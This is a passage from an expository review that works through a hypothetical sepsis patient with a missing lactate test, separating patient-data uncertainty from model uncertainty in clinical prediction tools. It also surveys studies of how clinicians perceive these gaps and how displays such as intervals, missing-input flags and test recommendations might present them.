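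For the variance that would remain, square the standard deviations in the table and weight them in the same way:

0.5 × 0.034² + 0.3 × 0.062² + 0.2 × 0.080² ≈ 0.003

This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The missing test accounts for about 93% of the total variance of 0.044.

*SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division for a real tool, which uses 26 vital signs and laboratory tests to predict sepsis in the next four hours. In data from three sources, between 65% and 75% of the values were missing. Missing values accounted for the larger part of the variance for the first 15 hours after admission, and that part then fell substantially as results came in. So Mr Hall, who has just arrived and whose prediction is uncertain mostly because of missing data, is probably typical of patients in those hours.

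### Assuming a normal lactate

Many systems would assume that Mr Hall's lactate is normal and show a risk of 10.9%. If they also showed an interval, it would run from 5.8% to 19.6%, entirely below the treatment threshold. A doctor would see a fairly precise estimate and no reason to treat, although there is a 20% chance that the model would put his risk at 64.6% if someone measured his lactate.

Assuming a lactate of 1 also shrinks the stated uncertainty, because it puts Mr Hall on a flatter part of the logistic curve. The same error in L moves his risk by 3.4 points there, compared with 8.0 at a lactate of 4.

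Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, found the same pattern in a neural network trained to forecast the forces under people's feet as they walked, using recordings from 165 people with and without Parkinson's disease. When he hid half of the sensor channels and filled them with averages, the network's error rose to 3.6 times its previous level, while its estimated uncertainty fell by 60%. He got that estimate by running the network eight times with random parts switched off, so it reflected uncertainty about the network but did not account for error in the filled-in values. Forecasting these forces is very different from predicting sepsis, and another type of network in the study did not show the same fall in uncertainty. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about relying on a tool's stated uncertainty to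 identify patients with missing data.

### What the test would settle

If the result is 1, Mr Hall's risk is 10.9% and the upper end of his interval is just below the 20% threshold. About 1 in 50 of the plausible sets of weights would still put him above it. If the result is 4, his whole interval is far above the threshold. In both cases, the test result determines the model's recommendation.

If the lactate result is 2, his risk is 23.1%, but the interval runs from 13.2% to 37.4%, so it is still unclear whether he is above the 20% threshold. About 30% of the plausible sets of weights would put him below it. His record is now complete, so the remaining uncertainty is all model uncertainty, and a second lactate test will not reduce it. The laboratory would report about 2 again unless his condition had changed. A change would matter to his doctor, since De Pascale and colleagues note that a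 rising lactate during the first day is associated with higher mortality, but the model would give a new risk with the same standard error. The developers would need nearly 14 times as many training patients to raise the bottom of the interval above 20%.

So the test has a 70% chance of settling the model's recommendation and a 30% chance of leaving Mr Hall in the same position as the woman with the rare illnesses. His doctor should know this before sending the sample. After a result of 2, the model's prediction slightly favours treatment, and the examination and the rest of his history should count for more than the difference between 23% and 20%.

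### The shares depend on the order of the split

The calculation estimated the uncertainty that would remain after the test. One can also start with the model: hold each plausible set of weights fixed, measure how much the risk varies with lactate, and average the results. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, show that the total is the same in any order but that the separate terms can differ. In one of their examples, a source of uncertainty has its own share of the total in only one of the two orders. An earlier paper, *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024), makes the same point about models with any number of layers.

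For Mr Hall, the order hardly matters. If an error in the weights shifts L by the same amount at every lactate level, starting with the model raises the missing test's share from 93% to about 94%. The difference can be much larger when the uncertainty about the model concerns the missing predictor.

Suppose another patient is equally likely to have normal or raised lactate, and the developers have two equally plausible models. Model A ignores lactate and gives a risk of 30% either way. Model B gives 10% if lactate is normal and 50% if it is raised. The four possible risks have a variance of 0.02. Averaging the two models first gives 20% for a normal result and 40% for a raised one. These have a variance of 0.01, so by this method the missing test accounts for half the total. Calculating the variance within each model first gives 0 for model A and 0.04 for model B. These average 0.02, so by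 this method the missing test accounts for all of it.

Both calculations are correct, but only the one that gives half answers the doctor's question. After a raised result, the doctor still would not know whether the risk was 30% or 50%. Yin and colleagues' formula uses the order that attributes all the uncertainty to the missing test, so when a model's estimate of how much a test matters is uncertain, their method can overstate how much the test will help. A developer who reports shares like these should calculate them with the test first.

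The share also depends on the scale. If we divide the variance of L instead of the variance of the risk, the missing lactate contributes 0.9² × 1.29 = 1.04 (1.29 is the variance of the three lactate values) and the model contributes 0.35² = 0.12, so the lactate's share is 90%. Effects add up on this scale, so the order makes no difference if the error is uniform. Lai and colleagues also measure missing-data uncertainty on this scale. It is therefore reasonable to say that Mr Hall's uncertainty comes mostly from the missing lactate, but the method cannot justify a figure as exact as 93%.

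### The plausible lactates come from a model too

The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are predictions based on patients whose lactate was measured, so they may be too pessimistic for Mr Hall, who was not tested. If the right probabilities for untested patients are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, his average risk is 15%, which is below the treatment threshold. The standard deviation due to the missing lactate falls from 20 percentage points to 12, but the missing test still accounts for 89% of the variance.

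The finding that most of the doubt comes from the missing lactate result is therefore more trustworthy than the 25.3% figure. That finding holds even when the assumed probabilities change a lot, and would fail only if his lactate were nearly certain. The same change in probabilities alters the 25.3% enough to change the decision.

Yin and colleagues assume that missing values follow a bell curve, but a bell curve with the same mean and spread as Mr Hall's three values would put about 5% of his plausible lactates below zero, which is impossible. They also approximate the risk by a straight line around the best estimate, and train their model to make this approximation more accurate. For an ordinary logistic model like Mr Hall's, the straight line would give a standard deviation of 17 points instead of 20.

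Any error in these probabilities will stop affecting Mr Hall's prediction once his lactate result arrives, because the software will no longer need them. At the bedside, the doctor can therefore treat this uncertainty as part of the missing-test problem, since measuring lactate resolves both. One could argue that it is model uncertainty, because developers could reduce it with better data, but other model uncertainty would remain after the test.

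The hospital still has reason to get the probabilities right, because the predicted risk for every patient who is never tested depends on them. For a few weeks, it could check them by measuring lactate in a random sample of the patients whom staff would have left untested, though this would require some extra blood samples.

### The average is already the right risk

If the model and the probabilities are correct, 253 of every 1,000 patients with Mr Hall's record have sepsis. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) derives the general rule that the risk given only the recorded values equals the risk given complete data, averaged over the plausible missing values, provided that the fact that they are missing carries no further information. On this view, 25.3% is as good a prediction as any other for the information it uses, and the missing lactate is no more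 reason to call it uncertain than the lack of a record of his grandmother's illnesses.

*A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* also tested averaging on real patients, using the mean of each patient's 100 simulated risks as the prediction. In most comparisons, this ranked patients better than separate models trained only on the remaining values. Filling in Mr Hall's missing lactate with the average value, 1.9, would instead give a risk of only 21.6%.

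The objection is right about the decision to be made now. If the laboratory is closed until morning, the doctor should treat, because 25.3% is above 20%. The spread from 10.9% to 64.6% doesn't affect that decision, because nobody can find out before then where in that range Mr Hall lies.

The spread has value when the test is possible. At a threshold of 20%, one missed case of sepsis counts as four unnecessary treatments, as it did for the man at 20%. On that scale, testing reduces the expected loss for 100 patients like Mr Hall from 75 unnecessary treatments to the equivalent of 52. All of the gain comes from the patients whose result is 1, since the others get treatment with or without the test.

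The result must also arrive in time. In their paper on heart-surgery patients, Yin and colleagues report that most laboratory results at their hospital come back within 30 to 60 minutes, while brain MRI can take from 40 minutes to nearly four hours. As De Pascale and colleagues summarise them, the 2026 sepsis guidelines allow a rapid assessment before antibiotics when sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock. They call for antibiotics within three hours if infection remains the most likely cause, and immediately in septic shock. If Mr Hall's low blood pressure is a sign of shock, a lactate result will come too late to inform the decision to start antibiotics, but it can still guide his care afterwards.

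Patient-data uncertainty therefore depends on the situation as well as the record. The same gap is worth reporting at noon, when the laboratory is open, but useless to report at midnight if it is closed. Likewise, the 0.35 should affect what the doctor does only if there is other evidence to seek, such as a colleague's opinion or a period of observation.

### What neither figure includes

Neither standard deviation includes the uncertainty in the outcome itself. If his lactate were 4 and the model were perfect, Mr Hall would still have a 35% chance of not having sepsis.

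The figures also omit uncertainty about modelling choices and applicability, which Barreñada and colleagues describe as "mostly invisible and hardly quantifiable". The 39-point range in their ovarian tumour experiment was an average, and the ranges for individual women varied from 5 to 99 points.

If the risks follow a bell curve, a 95% range of 39 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points. Using 10 points instead of 5.5 in Mr Hall's split would lower the missing lactate's share from 93% to about 81%. This is only a rough illustration, because the 39 points come from another disease and are not an uncertainty interval. It suggests that the missing test would still be the larger source of uncertainty before the result arrives, and that the intervals in the table are too narrow for the doctor to rely on afterwards.

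A model that does not suit the hospital is more dangerous, because it can lead to the wrong decision with little change to the split. At the US trauma centres described earlier, CRASH overestimated risk by the equivalent of about 0.6 in L. Suppose the sepsis tool does the same in Mr Hall's hospital. The correct risks for lactates of 1, 2 and 4 would then be about 6%, 14% and 50%, and the average would be 17% instead of 25%. Mr Hall and every patient like him with a lactate of 2 would be below the treatment threshold. The missing test would account for 92% of the variance, almost the same share as before.

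The hospital can detect this error only by checking the model's calibration on its own past patients, and it has to do that before Mr Hall arrives. Neither his record nor any number of simulated lactate values would reveal it.

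## Whether clinicians think only of model error

Most of the uncertainty in Mr Hall's risk comes from his missing lactate, but knowing this helps only a doctor who thinks to look for missing values. A common claim is that clinicians don't think to. On this view, a doctor who doubts a predicted risk worries that the algorithm is inaccurate or opaque, and forgets that it may have lacked an important test result. Mr Hall's doctor would then accept or dismiss the tool's figure without ordering a lactate test.

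Several studies contradict the strong claim that clinicians do not see gaps in a patient's record as a source of uncertainty at all. A weaker claim is that clinicians understand these gaps well but, when a tool's risk estimate looks wrong, blame the model without asking which of the patient's values it had. This fits what users of some hospital tools have told interviewers, although no study has tested it directly.

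### A prediction that failed

Harrigan and colleagues pre-registered their methods and predictions before the interviews began. One prediction was that participants would not mention "data sparsity", or gaps in the patient's data, as a source of uncertainty. The researchers reasoned that an interview about a predictive model would lead people to describe only the model's inaccuracies.

The researchers interviewed five clinicians for 30 to 40 minutes each. Four had worked with patients for more than ten years. The five were a convenience sample of hospital staff who already had some contact with machine learning projects. Their self-rated experience with model uncertainty ranged from none to expert. The interviewers described a model that estimates a child's risk of cardiac arrest, said that the uncertainty of the risk score could change, and asked where that uncertainty might come from. They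 then used three sketches of uncertain risks to prompt further discussion.

All five clinicians named both gaps in the data and the model itself as sources of uncertainty, contrary to the prediction that they would think only of model error. All five said that gaps were common and that they already allowed for them when making decisions. Four said they gave a model's output less weight when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a detached lead or too short a period of monitoring. The clinicians also thought the model lacked clinical judgement, and their trust in it stayed low whether its stated uncertainty was large or small.

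Five people can refute a claim about all clinicians, but they are too few to estimate how many think this way. Even if they had been a random sample, five out of five would be compatible with a true proportion as low as about 48%. They also probably knew more about machine learning than most of their colleagues. The interviewers asked them directly for "sources" of uncertainty, in the plural, a question that busy doctors don't get when a risk appears on the screen.

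The four who gave the model less weight did so when they knew that something was wrong with the data. A nurse can see that a lead has come off a child, but not that software has filled in a laboratory result. When a lead comes off, someone should reattach it as well as giving the output less weight. The clinicians would probably have found the detached lead, because they said they would always reassess a patient whose predicted risk rose, however uncertain the figure was.

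### What clinicians do about gaps

Doctors also have their own methods for dealing with missing values. *Expert Study on Interpretable Machine Learning Models with Missing Data* (Stempfle, James and colleagues, 2024) surveyed clinicians at 29 French trauma centres, mostly specialists in anaesthesia and intensive care. The abstract gives the number surveyed as 71, but the results section reports that 214 clinicians received the survey and 55 responded, of whom 20 completed it. Some findings are based on as few as 12 answers.

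The survey asked the clinicians how they would use three simple models for a patient at risk of haemorrhagic shock (a dangerous loss of blood) whose maximum heart rate was missing. One model was a points score in which the heart rate could add 2 points. A patient with 2 points from the other entries would have a risk of 32% without the extra points and 88% with them.

Many doctors said that when a score lacks a value, they estimate it from the patient's history and condition. Some assume the worst to avoid underestimating the risk, although one warned that this wastes resources. Others calculate part of the score or leave it out. One suggested substituting another blood-clotting test when the usual one is unavailable. In all these cases, doctors were responding to patient-data uncertainty without any help from software.

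The clinicians were less happy with software filling gaps with averages. Most considered an average haemoglobin value irrelevant to an individual, and some feared that it would hide a high risk. The fear is reasonable, since filling gaps with population averages made the model from Lai's group underestimate risk. Several respondents wanted any filled-in value to be clearly marked and shown with its uncertainty.

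The clinicians were also suspicious of MICE, which estimates each missing value from the rest of the patient's record. They chose black-box methods like it in only 6 of 51 cases. MICE comes closer than an average to the individual estimate they wanted, but they couldn't follow how it produced its estimates, and one pointed out that the clinician would still be responsible for the decision. Their answers were not entirely consistent, because when they matched methods to particular models, filling in the average was among the most popular choices for points scores and decision trees.

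About half of the 20 clinicians who answered were confident that they could explain the points score and the decision tree with a value missing, and they interpreted the results correctly. Only six got the right answer for a logistic model, the type used in IMPACT and CRASH. A doctor may therefore know that a value is missing but be unable to judge whether it could change the decision.

Because this survey was about missing values, it can't show whether doctors would have thought of them unprompted. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*. They asked eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals open questions about Q-ADDS, an early-warning score that combines a patient's vital signs from a single set of observations and alerts staff when the total is high.

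The interviewees said that measurement errors and one-off readings caused many false alerts. For example, a single unusually high breathing rate could produce a high score and an unnecessary alert. Senior nurses wanted their staff to look for simple causes first, such as a badly fitted oxygen mask. These concerns are about the patient's data, and staff could address them at the bedside by repeating a measurement or adjusting a mask.

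The same people criticised the model. Nurses said that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores. Doctors complained that it ignored what was normal for a patient, so someone whose blood pressure was always low kept triggering alerts. Measuring the blood pressure again would not help, because the score has no input for the patient's usual value.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent study, which surveyed 57 clinicians in intensive and emergency care at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in 2025 and interviewed 11. The main barriers it identified were over-reliance on AI, too little training and poor data. The researchers sorted the themes from the interviews and written comments into six groups, one of which was concerns about data. The participants responded to mock alerts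 and hypothetical cases, and several of the researchers were working on a trial of a similar alert.

Even so, clinicians' trust does not seem to depend only on the amount of data. Of the 57 clinicians surveyed, 75% would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care and 44% for an emergency patient without a diagnosis. An intensive care patient usually has many more measurements than a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department, yet trust was equally low for both. The clinicians may have been thinking mainly about how harmful a mistake would be.

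### Where the model gets the blame

The best support for the weak version of the claim comes from users of a sepsis tool built into Epic, a widely used electronic record system. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used it. They asked each to describe a recent sepsis case and the tool's role in it. The clinicians said the tool was late, inaccurate and unexplained, and didn't help them decide what to do next. All six had come to ignore it. Missing patient data was not among their main complaints.

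Yet missing data was part of the reason for the late alerts. When a doctor first sees a patient, many vital signs and laboratory results do not exist or have not reached the electronic record. The doctor can examine the patient and suspect sepsis at once, but the software needs those data first. One emergency physician said that following the tool would put her department three to four hours behind its own diagnoses. Two of the six described alerts that arrived after they had diagnosed sepsis and begun ordering tests and antibiotics.

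A better algorithm might predict more accurately from the first few measurements, but it could not use a lactate result from a sample nobody had taken. Some of what the clinicians saw as a bad model was therefore patient-data uncertainty, which earlier tests or faster data entry would reduce. Six interviews cannot show how much. The clinicians also reported many false alerts, and they may have been right that the model was poor.

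The clinicians said that when they diagnose sepsis themselves, they form a hypothesis, order tests to fill the gaps, revise the hypothesis when the results arrive and then decide. They obviously knew that they lacked information about the patient, but they did not list this among the tool's problems.

The researchers later showed the same six clinicians a prototype of SepsisLab, which lists the missing tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. All responded positively, and one physician said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." They readily thought about the tool's missing inputs once these were on the screen. But they were reacting to a demonstration by the people who built it, and favourable comments are weaker evidence than a change in what doctors order.

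Clinicians may like a tool without knowing much about how it works. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used a sepsis system called TREWS for at least six months at a community hospital in the north-eastern US. The clinicians found it more reliable than the simple rule it had replaced. Most could not say how the two worked differently, and some wrongly believed that TREWS just checked whether measurements crossed fixed limits.

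The clinicians still had a clear idea of what TREWS lacked. An emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning signs visible to someone at the bedside. This is a doubt about the model's choice of predictors, since TREWS would lack those signs even if every field in the record were filled in. The clinicians in *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England* had a similar concern about a tool that predicts liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy. They didn't know how accurate it was, and feared that diet, exercise and other illnesses, which its blood tests don't capture, could affect its recommendations.

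*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding clinicians who think only about the model. The study asked eight Dutch hospital clinicians what they would want to know about a prediction tool, and eight AI experts what clinicians ought to know. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients were included and who had been left out, and they wanted more useful performance measures than the AUC. It was the AI experts who suggested showing an uncertainty band. None of the study's themes concerned missing values in the patient's own record.

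That omission is weak evidence, because the researchers showed each participant three kinds of document that describe a model as a whole. Someone writing such a document before Mr Hall arrived couldn't know that his lactate would be missing, so people commenting on it have little reason to bring up missing patient data. The clinicians' questions were sensible, since knowing who was in the training data would help a doctor judge the 20% given to the woman with the rare illnesses.

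### Telling clinicians the reason for the doubt

In the studies described so far, clinicians had to work out why a prediction might be wrong. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead told clinicians the reason and examined what difference it made. They surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI agents that might one day prescribe drugs on their own. The clinicians considered two cases that such an agent had passed to them because its confidence was low. In one, several drugs were reasonable and the evidence did not clearly favour any. In the other, the agent's training data included few patients like the one being treated.

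Most respondents thought the reason mattered. Of those who answered, 59.8% said the two cases required fundamentally different approaches, and another 9.8% saw minor differences. A further 22.7% would have approached both the same way, and the rest were unsure. Respondents' preferences for what the agent should display also changed between the two cases.

| What the screen should show | Several reasonable drugs | Patient rare in the training data |
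|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with the agent's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Other answers | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The second row is a form of abstention, and support for it tripled when the uncertainty came from the training data. General dislike of AI prescribing can't explain the increase, because the same people answered for both cases. But abstention did not get a majority even for the unfamiliar patient, and more than a third of respondents still wanted to see the options. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system. The question also asked whether the cases were "meaningfully different", which may have encouraged people to say yes.

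These results show that many clinicians will respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty when someone explains them, but the researchers did not include patient-data uncertainty. They defined epistemic uncertainty as model uncertainty caused by sparse or biased training data. No case involved an agent that was unsure because, for example, nobody had measured the patient's kidney function, and no answer option let clinicians ask the agent to name the missing test.

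When asked in the survey what AI researchers were neglecting, one clinician wrote that "medical records are often incomplete" or contain inaccurate or outdated information, and had little confidence in automated decisions based on them. Harrigan's group had expected clinicians to overlook gaps in patient data. In both studies, clinicians brought up missing patient values, which the researchers had left out of their definitions or expectations.

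### Why doctors may blame the model

Researchers have observed several features of hospital tools that could make a doctor blame the model for a problem with the data. Nobody has tested whether any of them does, so the causal part of each explanation below is conjecture.

Silent imputation is the explanation with the clearest mechanism. Software often fills in missing values without showing it, and several clinicians in the French survey wanted to know when this happens. Clinicians who can't see that a value was filled in may mistake the effect of missing data for an error by the model, though this is a conjecture.

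Suppose Mr Hall's lactate hasn't been measured, so the sepsis tool uses a normal value and gives him a risk of 10.9%. A woman in the next bed has normal blood pressure and a measured lactate of 3, so the same formula gives her 21%. Mr Hall looks much more ill than she does. His doctor could reasonably conclude that the model can't identify who is sick, although it would give Mr Hall 64.6% if his lactate were measured at 4.

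Several of the Epic users couldn't understand why an obvious case of sepsis sometimes had a lower score than a less obvious one. Either missing values or a poor model could explain this, and the interviews aren't enough to tell which. A hospital could investigate by collecting the cases that its doctors thought the tool had badly misjudged and checking which inputs were missing at the time.

Software can show clinicians when patient data are missing. The protocol for a trial of a tool for heart-bypass patients, *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, specifies that missing values for the most important predictors will not be imputed. Instead, the tool will issue an "incomplete data advisory" and lower its stated confidence.

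A related explanation is that users can't see which inputs the tool had. Interviews about four tools fit this fairly well. Staff were using three of the tools, and the fourth, a cardiac arrest model, was not yet in clinical use.

| Tool | Its inputs | What the interviewees said about patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest model | Six signals from the bedside monitor | All five named gaps in the data |
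| Q-ADDS | Eight observations that nurses collect | Errors and one-off readings cause false alerts |
| TREWS | A list on the alert page, which users had little time to study | The system lacks what staff see at the bedside |
| Epic's sepsis tool | Too many inputs for one physician to remember, with the explanation hard to find | Alerts come too late, which they saw as a fault in the tool |

People talked about faulty and missing measurements when the inputs were few and familiar, and about the tool when the inputs were numerous and hard to see. But the studies took place in different hospitals and the interviewers asked different questions, so something other than the inputs may explain the pattern.

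Adding a list of inputs to the screen may not be enough either. Epic's tool displayed how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six clinicians knew about the display. TREWS listed the patient's values and marked the most important with a star, but its users seldom had time to explore such features.

Stars like these also have the weakness that a missing value could never get one if the tool fills gaps with averages. The TREWS developers measured a value's importance by replacing it with the population average and seeing how much the predicted risk changed. If the tool had already filled in that average, the risk would not change. A doctor looking at Mr Hall's stars would see his low blood pressure marked as important, and nothing to suggest that his lactate mattered more.

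The single number on the screen is a weaker explanation. One Epic user said that he looked only at the colour of the score, and several could not interpret the number or decide what to do about it. But a number without an interval shows neither the limits of the training data nor a missing lactate, so it could explain why a doctor overlooks both kinds of uncertainty, but not why the doctor would think of the model and forget the patient's data.

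Accuracy figures for whole populations could explain that difference. The documents the Dutch clinicians saw describe the training data and average performance. A doctor who learns about a tool from them learns to ask whether the model is accurate, but has no figure for its accuracy when lactate is missing. No study has compared doctors who received only overall accuracy figures with doctors who also received figures for patients with missing values, so the effect on their reasoning is a guess.

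Clinicians may also leave missing data out of their complaints because they consider it their own responsibility. Collecting information is an ordinary part of diagnosis, and the five clinicians at the children's hospital said they already allowed for gaps. A doctor who thinks "I need to get a lactate" may not see the missing test as a defect in the tool, and so may not mention it when an interviewer asks about the tool. In that case, the weak version of the claim would be partly a product of the interview questions.

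A simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would show clinicians a case like Mr Hall's, with a risk that seems too low for how ill he looks, and ask why the figure might be wrong, without first mentioning uncertainty. A random half of the clinicians would also see a line stating that lactate was missing and that the software had assumed a normal value. If many more in that group named the missing test, the failure to display missing data would be at least part of why doctors blame the model. If most clinicians in both groups asked for a lactate result, even the weak version of the claim would be in doubt.

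## What to show the clinician

Most data-driven decision-support tools don't show clinicians how reliable a prediction is. By the end of March 2024, journals had described 130 such tools that had reached clinical practice or that their developers had made public. Forty expressed no uncertainty, and another 68 gave only a probability, such as "risk of X = 70%", with no indication of how far to trust it. About half a dozen put an interval around a probability or score, and one coloured its output greener when the expected error was smaller.

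A probability on its own shows only the chance of the outcome, so Mr Hall's 25% would look the same if none of his data were missing. Designers who want to show more have several choices to make. The evidence on each is limited and comes mostly from small studies of prototypes.

### One interval or two

Developers could show a single interval covering every source of uncertainty they can calculate, or a separate range for each source. The table compares these options for Mr Hall and for the woman with the rare illnesses, assuming her risk could plausibly lie anywhere from 6% to 45%.

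| Patient | Single combined interval | Range from missing data | Range from the limited training sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Hall, lactate not measured | 6% to 73% | 11% to 65% | 16% to 37% |
| Mr Hall, lactate of 2 | 13% to 37% | None | 13% to 37% |
| Woman with rare illnesses | 6% to 45% | None | 6% to 45% |

The combined interval is wide in the first and third rows, so a doctor would learn that both predictions are doubtful, but would need the separate ranges to see that a blood test could help only Mr Hall. The last column shows the kind of interval that CRASH displays. Before the test, that interval would leave out most of the doubt about Mr Hall.

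The argument against showing two ranges is that people already struggle to read one. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested forecasts of how much care a ward's patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Sixteen nurses and shift planners saw the forecasts with and without 95% intervals. They often misread the intervals, and seeing them made participants less confident in their decisions. Their average trust rating hardly changed (4.97 without intervals and 4.80 with them). Lower confidence can be good if people were overconfident, but misreading the intervals is still a problem. Staffing forecasts differ from patient risk predictions, though there is little reason to expect intervals to be easier to read in an emergency.

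One solution is to draw attention to an interval only when it matters. Missing data made risk scores uncertain in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, so Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues designed a screen with the unit's staff over 16 months (*The HEART Interface*, 2026). For each complication, such as stroke or kidney failure, a dot marks the patient's risk and a line through it shows the interval. If the interval extends into another risk category, the bar gets a dashed border.

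The unit overview normally leaves out minimal risks, but it includes one if the uncertainty means the risk might be moderate. This rule would help a patient like Mr Hall, whose risk is 10.9% with an assumed normal lactate. A screen that listed only high risks would omit him. However, the dashed border doesn't show why the risk is uncertain. If the developers added model uncertainty to the interval, the border would look the same for a patient with a complete record.

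A sensible compromise is to show one risk and a short statement of the main reason for doubt, with the separate ranges available in the details. This is a judgement, because none of these studies compared one interval with two.

### Missing inputs and their age

All five clinicians in the study by Harrigan and colleagues stressed that they needed to know which measurements had caused a change in the risk or in its uncertainty. The researchers recommend putting the sources of uncertainty, and how much each contributes, at the top level of the display. Expressing a model's uncertainty in terms of its inputs lets clinicians decide what to monitor more closely or when to discount the prediction.

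The screen should name only the missing values that could move the risk across the treatment threshold. A full list would not help, because for a new patient it would often include most of the tool's inputs. For each value it names, the screen should give the value the software used instead, for example "Lactate: not measured, average of 1.9 used". Mr Hall's doctor could then see at once that his estimated risk depends on a substituted value.

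Displays should also mark old values. In *Be Really Careful about That*, Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) showed seven physicians and eight nurses prototype displays of an early-warning score. One physician liked the idea of greying out laboratory results more than 18 or 24 hours old. The "comet graph", a more elaborate design that used colour and shape to show how old the measurements were and how much they varied, was unpopular. The paper's title comes from another physician, who warned that clinicians already know what the colours and bold type in their record system mean and will not switch to a different scheme under stress.

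The same study describes a physician who sent home a patient with an oxygen saturation of 100%, without knowing that the patient was receiving extra oxygen. Every number on the display was correct, but it didn't show the oxygen supply, which the emergency department later added. A list of missing inputs would not have caught this, because the saturation reading was present and software can flag missing data only for inputs that its designers thought to include.

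Some models already take the age of a value into account without showing it. COMPOSER, a sepsis model that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) present in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, multiplies each vital sign and laboratory result by a weight that shrinks as the result ages:

weight = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α² × hours/24))]

A fresh result has a weight of 1. The model learns a separate α for each measurement, starting from 1. When α is 1, a day-old result has a weight of about 0.54. The developers rescale every measurement to have an average of 0, so the shrinking weight moves an old result towards the average.

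This is a reasonable way to treat old data, but it can confuse someone watching the screen. Suppose Mr Hall's tool did the same, and his lactate was 4 yesterday and nobody has measured it since. The model would now use about 3.0, and his risk would have fallen from 65% to 43% without any new information. A doctor who saw only the risk might think he was recovering. A note that the lactate result was 24 hours old would explain the fall and prompt a new measurement.

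### Which test would help

SepsisLab also recommends tests. Zhang and colleagues designed its screen as a panel beside the patient's ordinary record, and used the same scoring scale as Epic's tool so that clinicians would find it familiar. On its graph, a solid line shows the risk since admission, a dashed line the forecast, and a grey band the uncertainty. Above the graph, a bar chart ranks the five missing tests that would most reduce that uncertainty. To rank them, the software draws 500 plausible results for each test and calculates how much uncertainty would remain on average.

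Clicking on a test adds a red line and a red band that show how the forecast and its uncertainty might change. Clinicians can select several tests and compare combinations before ordering any of them.

The researchers simulated the benefit with past intensive care records. They deleted all the laboratory results, to imitate a patient who had just arrived, and let the software choose which to restore. The model's AUC was 0.79 with no results, 0.89 with the 9.6% that the software chose, and 0.90 with all of them. For a logistic model, the corresponding figures were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.79. So a small share of the results produced nearly all the gain in AUC. But the software could choose only among tests that doctors had originally ordered, and the simulation didn't measure whether anyone would have treated a patient differently.

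The same six clinicians who had come to ignore Epic's tool then tried the prototype for about 30 minutes each, on records from five patients with sepsis and five without. All six said they would use the recommendations. The nurse thought a prompt to order a test would work better in intensive care than the existing sepsis alert, because it gave staff some information. Two clinicians said the preview also helped them understand the model. Several were unsure how reliable such a complex model would be.

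The preview is clearer if it lists the possible test results with the risk for each, because those results can be very different. Measuring Mr Hall's lactate will leave an average uncertainty of about 5.5 percentage points. A preview that drew this as a band around his present 25% would show a range of about 14% to 36%. That is almost exactly the range he would get with a lactate of 2, the one result that would leave the decision open, although the test is more likely to settle it.

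The software in the SepsisLab paper recommends more tests when the entropy of the predicted risk exceeds a limit. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is 0 when the risk is 0% or 100% and highest, at 1 on the usual scale, when the risk is 50%. Mr Hall's entropy is 0.82 before the test and would rise to 0.94 after a lactate of 4, even though no data would then be missing and his treatment would be clear. A rule like this detects risks near 50%, whether or not missing data is the cause. To decide when to ask for a test, it is better to check whether the missing value could move the risk across the treatment threshold, as Lai's group did for the heart scans.

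### The trend over time

In the children's hospital study, four of the five clinicians followed the trend of a prediction to understand the patient's condition. Harrigan and colleagues used three hand-drawn sketches of a risk changing over time to learn how clinicians interpreted its uncertainty. The first had a plain error band around the line. The second varied the band's width to show the uncertainty, which made periods of low uncertainty stand out. The third used fading colour to mark periods of high uncertainty.

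At first, all five preferred the plain band, because it showed "what the value is and what the error is". But when the interviewers asked how the band might affect their treatment plans, they talked mainly about the risk itself. The band of varying width led all five to discuss how the risk and its uncertainty were related. None trusted the fading version, because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. Two found both of the less familiar sketches unintuitive.

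The researchers intended the sketches to start a conversation rather than to identify the best display, and five people were too few to do that reliably. But the reactions show that a display can be popular and still fail to make people think about uncertainty. The researchers cite a finding by Kale and colleagues that people tend to discount uncertainty when a chart emphasises the average. That may explain why people shown the plain band, with its prominent central line, discussed only the score.

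The clinicians whom Butler and colleagues interviewed also wanted to see trends in the scores. One physician said he would probably ignore a high score if it was falling and look at the patients who were getting worse. The useful period for a trend depended on the ward. One physician suggested about eight hours for an emergency department and up to three days for intensive care.

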